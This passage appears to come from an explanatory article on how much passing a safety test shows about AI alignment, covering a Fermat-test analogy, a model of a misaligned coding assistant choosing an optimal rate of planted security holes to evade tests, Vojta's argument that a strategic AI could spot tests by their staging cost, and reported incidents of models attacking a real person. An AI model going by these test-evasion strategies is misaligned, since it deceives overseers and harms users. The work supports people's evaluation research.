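2^15 = 32,768 = 2,184 × 15 + 8

The remainder is 8 instead of 2, so 15 is not prime.

But 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 is composite and passes the Fermat primality test for every base. If a prime p does not divide a, then a^(p − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For 3, 11 and 17, the exponents p − 1 are 2, 10 and 16. All three divide 560, so a^560 also leaves a remainder of 1, and a^561 leaves the same remainder as a. If p does divide a, both remainders are zero. Because the remainders match for all three primes, they also match for their product, 561. Someone who tried every base would get hundreds of passes and could still wrongly conclude that 561 is prime.

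A different test, Rabin–Miller, immediately shows that 561 is not prime. It uses the fact that if a number's square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by a prime n, the number itself must leave a remainder of 1 or n − 1. The square of 2^140 is 2^280, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. If 561 were prime, 2^140 would have to leave a remainder of 1 or 560, but it leaves 67.

A number picked at random is unlikely to be a Carmichael number like 561. But ARC points out that someone may find one by searching for a number that passes the Fermat test and also has a property that is rare among primes but common among composites. Developers who retrain a model until it passes a fixed safety test run a similar risk, because they select for whatever passes. Mathematicians also have a better test and a proof that it works, which these developers lack.

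### How much does a pass change the odds?

Kovařík and colleagues calculate what passing shows about a coding assistant under different assumptions. Its developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it is misaligned, meaning here that it would rather write code with security holes. The developer runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if none reveals a hole. Users then give it 10,000 tasks. The results, with the middle column worked out from the paper's figures, are:

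| If misaligned, the assistant | Chance that it passes | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Tasks with holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plants a hole in 1% of tasks, whatever happens** | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| **Plans ahead but can't recognise tests** | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| **Plans ahead and recognises every test** | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

The last column applies to a misaligned assistant that has passed. In the second row, the assistant chooses the probability p of planting a hole that gives it the most holes on average, allowing for the risk that a test exposes it. It therefore maximises

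(1 − p)^1,000 × 10,000p

The assistant's best choice is p = 1/1,001. The tests then have a 63 percent chance of exposing it, and they also limit how many holes it plants, because planting more would make it more likely to fail. In the third row, the developer learns nothing from 1,000 passes.

Most real cases probably lie between the second and third rows. Suppose some tasks in real use contain a sign that could not appear in a test. If these signs are common enough, a misaligned assistant can behave well whenever it sees none. It then passes every test, and more tests of the same kind make no difference. If the signs are rare, the assistant has to risk misbehaving during a test, and more tests can catch it.

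### What would a convincing test cost?

Vojta, in *If this were a test, how much would it cost?*, argues that the third row is a realistic danger in the situations that matter most. The argument makes four assumptions about the AI system:

- It is capable enough to cause serious harm.
- It is misaligned, so it would seize power or act against people's interests if it had the chance.
- It is strategic, so it plans and takes account of the consequences.
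- It knows in broad terms how its developers train, test and use it.

Vojta claims that tests before release would not catch such a system, not that one is likely. It would behave well unless it had strong evidence that a situation was real, and it could get that evidence by estimating how much effort the situation would take to stage. A tester needs only a minute to ask a model what it would do with stolen nuclear weapons. Work on a company's next AI model involves research data, internal messages and experiments that all have to agree with each other. An outsider would have to invent everything, and each added detail could contradict many others. If no tester would put in that much effort, the situation is probably real.

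The most important tasks tend to need the most real information, so convincing tests may be least practical where a failure would do the most harm. Vojta calls this a conjecture and has no formal proof.

One reader replied that a tester could generate the system's surroundings as needed and return to an earlier point whenever the system noticed a contradiction. The tester could also run the test years later with better tools. Vojta answered that in a complicated situation the system would keep finding contradictions, some with events far back, until building the real thing would take less work than simulating it. A test years later would come too late if the system had already acted on a real opportunity.

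Developers could also withhold information that makes real use easy to recognise. But they would have to withhold it during real use too, and a model without internet access or company data is much less useful.

Vojta finds it more promising for developers to test a model on their own real work, because an AI company already has the data and messages that an outsider would have to invent. But the tester still has to prevent real consequences, which may again require elaborate staging if the work is complicated. The tests also have to be frequent. If a company ran N perfectly realistic tests for every real task, the first misconduct would occur in a test with probability N/(N + 1). Nine tests per real task would make that 90 percent, but few companies would test that much.

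Recent incidents suggest that current models do not meet all the assumptions. Mythos 5 attacked a real person while writing that the person was simulated. In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the models were connected to the internet by mistake. A system that waited for proof that a situation was real before attacking would not have attacked in these cases. This offers little reassurance about later systems, which may be better at telling real situations from simulated ones.

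### When a pass is good evidence

Many dangerous systems are not strategic, and ordinary tests can catch them. The simulated exercises exposed Mythos 5 in 60 percent of runs, and Vojta agrees that testing is worthwhile for such failures. Even a strategic system may be caught if it can't tell which tasks are tests. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* examines the case where the person in charge hides from the AI whether a task is real.

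A pass is also better evidence if it comes from several kinds of test. In a replay of the July incident, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. When asked directly, the model then usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. But when it continued the task with all 16 additions, it kept attacking in every run, which a safety test made only of questions would have missed.

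*Evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool* argues for combining tests with other measures, such as penalties and a record of past behaviour. It compares evaluation to inspecting something before buying it, which can be worth paying for even if the inspection misses some faults. But developers must commit to testing properly and acting on the results.

The reasons behind a score can also help testers decide what to test next. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0 percent in the simulated exercises. GPT-5.5 was mostly stopped by practical obstacles, so a tester should remove some of them and rerun the exercises. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the rules or possible harm as its reason but often suspected a test, so a tester should give it exercises that it is less likely to recognise as tests.
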